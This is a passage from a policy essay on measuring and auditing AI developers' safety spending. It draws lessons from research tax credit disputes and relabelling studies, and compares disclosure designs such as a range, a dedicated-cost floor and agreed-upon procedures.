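Some of the credit's rules for mixed costs would suit a safety line. If an employee spends at least 80 percent of her time on qualifying research, the company counts all her pay, so it doesn't have to record a few hours of unrelated meetings. If she spends 70 percent, it counts 70 percent. Since 2017, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has also let large companies use the research expense in their audited accounts as the starting point for much of the claim, with adjustments. A safety figure could start from the same audited total.

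Disputes persist after more than forty years, and some concern joint costs. Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran experiments in plants that were making products for sale and claimed the cost of the raw materials. In 2012, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim for materials the company would have used anyway. This is the incremental rule, under which only $50 million of the invented developer's post-training would count.

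Other disputes concern records. In *Little Sandy Coal* (2023), a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a shipbuilder's claim for designing new vessels. The company argued that most parts of the vessels were new, but it couldn't show how much of its employees' work was experimentation. Another appeals court had been more lenient in *McFerrin* (2009), holding that if a company proves it did qualifying research, the trial court should estimate the cost even when the records are incomplete.

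The IRS loses money when a company claims too much of the tax credit, so it has a reason to examine large claims closely, and it can demand records. Nobody has a similar stake in an AI developer's safety-spending total. An independent practitioner can ask for the same records, but the developer is usually the practitioner's client.

### Relabelling, results, secrets and cost

The tax credit disputes suggest that companies will stretch a definition when they gain from it. China, for example, cut the tax rate of companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu estimated that about a quarter of the resulting increase in reported research was relabelled administrative expense. An AI developer could similarly relabel coding projects as safety work if customers or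 regulators rewarded a high safety total.

The records and tests above would catch crude relabelling, such as the $60 million in December. They would work less well against a developer that reorganised its work to fit the criteria, for example by giving product researchers a minor safety goal and calling their projects safety research. Counting nothing in doubtful cases helps, and so does reporting separate lines, because the suspicious growth would appear on one of them. The Chinese study also gives some reason for optimism. The inflated figure was still informative, because about three-quarters of the increase was real research even though companies had a large tax cut at stake.

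Critics can also object that a spending line rewards developers for spending instead of for making their systems safer. Suppose AI agents take over half of the developer's evaluations and find more problems at a tenth of the cost. Spending on that half falls from $40 million to $4 million, the published line drops from $80 million to $44 million, and an investor might think the company had become careless. A rival that paid twice as much for poor tests would look better.

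This is a good reason not to set a minimum for safety spending or tie executives' bonuses to the total, but a weaker reason not to publish the figure. Investors already read research expense without assuming that the company with the largest budget makes the best discoveries. The developer can explain a fall in spending, and it could publish the number of models it tested and the problems it found next to the cost. A reader with only those results would struggle to tell whether the developer was finding fewer problems because its models had improved or because it had stopped looking.

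Annual totals for classifiers or safety staff reveal little about how anything works, so the worry about trade secrets is mostly overstated. The sensitive number is the $1 billion for post-training, which competitors would want to know. Publishing only the $500 million wouldn't hide it, because the note discloses that this is half. A developer with a serious concern could leave joint costs out of the published total and state that it has done so.

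Compliance would cost money, a point opponents of the climate rule stressed. Grannis and colleagues warned that companies would have to track every weather-related cost from the start of the year, because several small amounts might add up to more than 1 percent. The SEC notes concerns that qualified assurance providers are scarce and could charge more, and that added legal risk could raise audit and insurance costs. Both problems could be worse for AI, because few people understand both auditing and frontier research.

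The amounts still look modest for a large developer. Suppose the invented developer pays $3 million a year for ten people to run the system, $1 million for software and $4 million for assurance. The total of $8 million is 0.6 percent of its safety spending. If each of its 400 safety staff also spends an hour a month recording time, the developer loses the working time of two or three full-time researchers. For a start-up with $20 million of total costs and $1 million of safety spending, even a $500,000 version of the system would take half of the safety budget. A requirement should therefore apply only to developers above some size, as the Illinois audit law does with its revenue threshold of $500 million.

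### Cheaper designs

Instead of the full note, a developer could publish a simple range from $430 million, which counts only dedicated work, to $1.85 billion, which counts every mixed cost in full. The practitioner would check both ends without having to judge how post-training costs were allocated. The range would be valid whatever share of the mixed costs a reader attributed to safety. But the top is more than four times the bottom, so a developer could move hundreds of millions of dollars between safety and other work and stay within the range.

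A developer could instead publish only the bottom of the range, as a floor: "We spent at least $430 million on work whose only purpose was safety." This leaves out joint costs, keeps the post-training budget private and needs fewer records. But the floor is more sensitive to relabelling, since the $60 million error is 14 percent of the floor and only 4.4 percent of the full total. Two developers could compare their floors if they used the same list of activities. The main drawback is that a developer that does most of its safety work within ordinary training would appear to spend much less on safety than it does.

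Agreed-upon procedures would cost the least. The developer might ask an accountant to match tagged computing hours to suppliers' bills and trace 100 safety payments to contracts. It might then publish the accountant's findings, which would not include an overall conclusion.

| Design | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Full note with reasonable assurance | The total and its parts follow published criteria, with no material error | Whether the criteria are the right ones |
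| Range | Safety spending lies between two checked amounts | Where it lies, and whether it changed |
| Dedicated-cost floor | The developer spent at least this much on work with no other purpose | Spending on classifiers, security and post-training |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The selected records matched, or didn't | Errors in records that nobody selected |

The floor is the best place to start because it is the most informative figure a developer can support without deciding what share of joint costs to count as safety spending. A developer with no project codes today would need to keep them for twelve months before it could get reasonable assurance on a full year. In the meantime, it could commission agreed-upon procedures on the first few months of records and fix any tagging errors they revealed.
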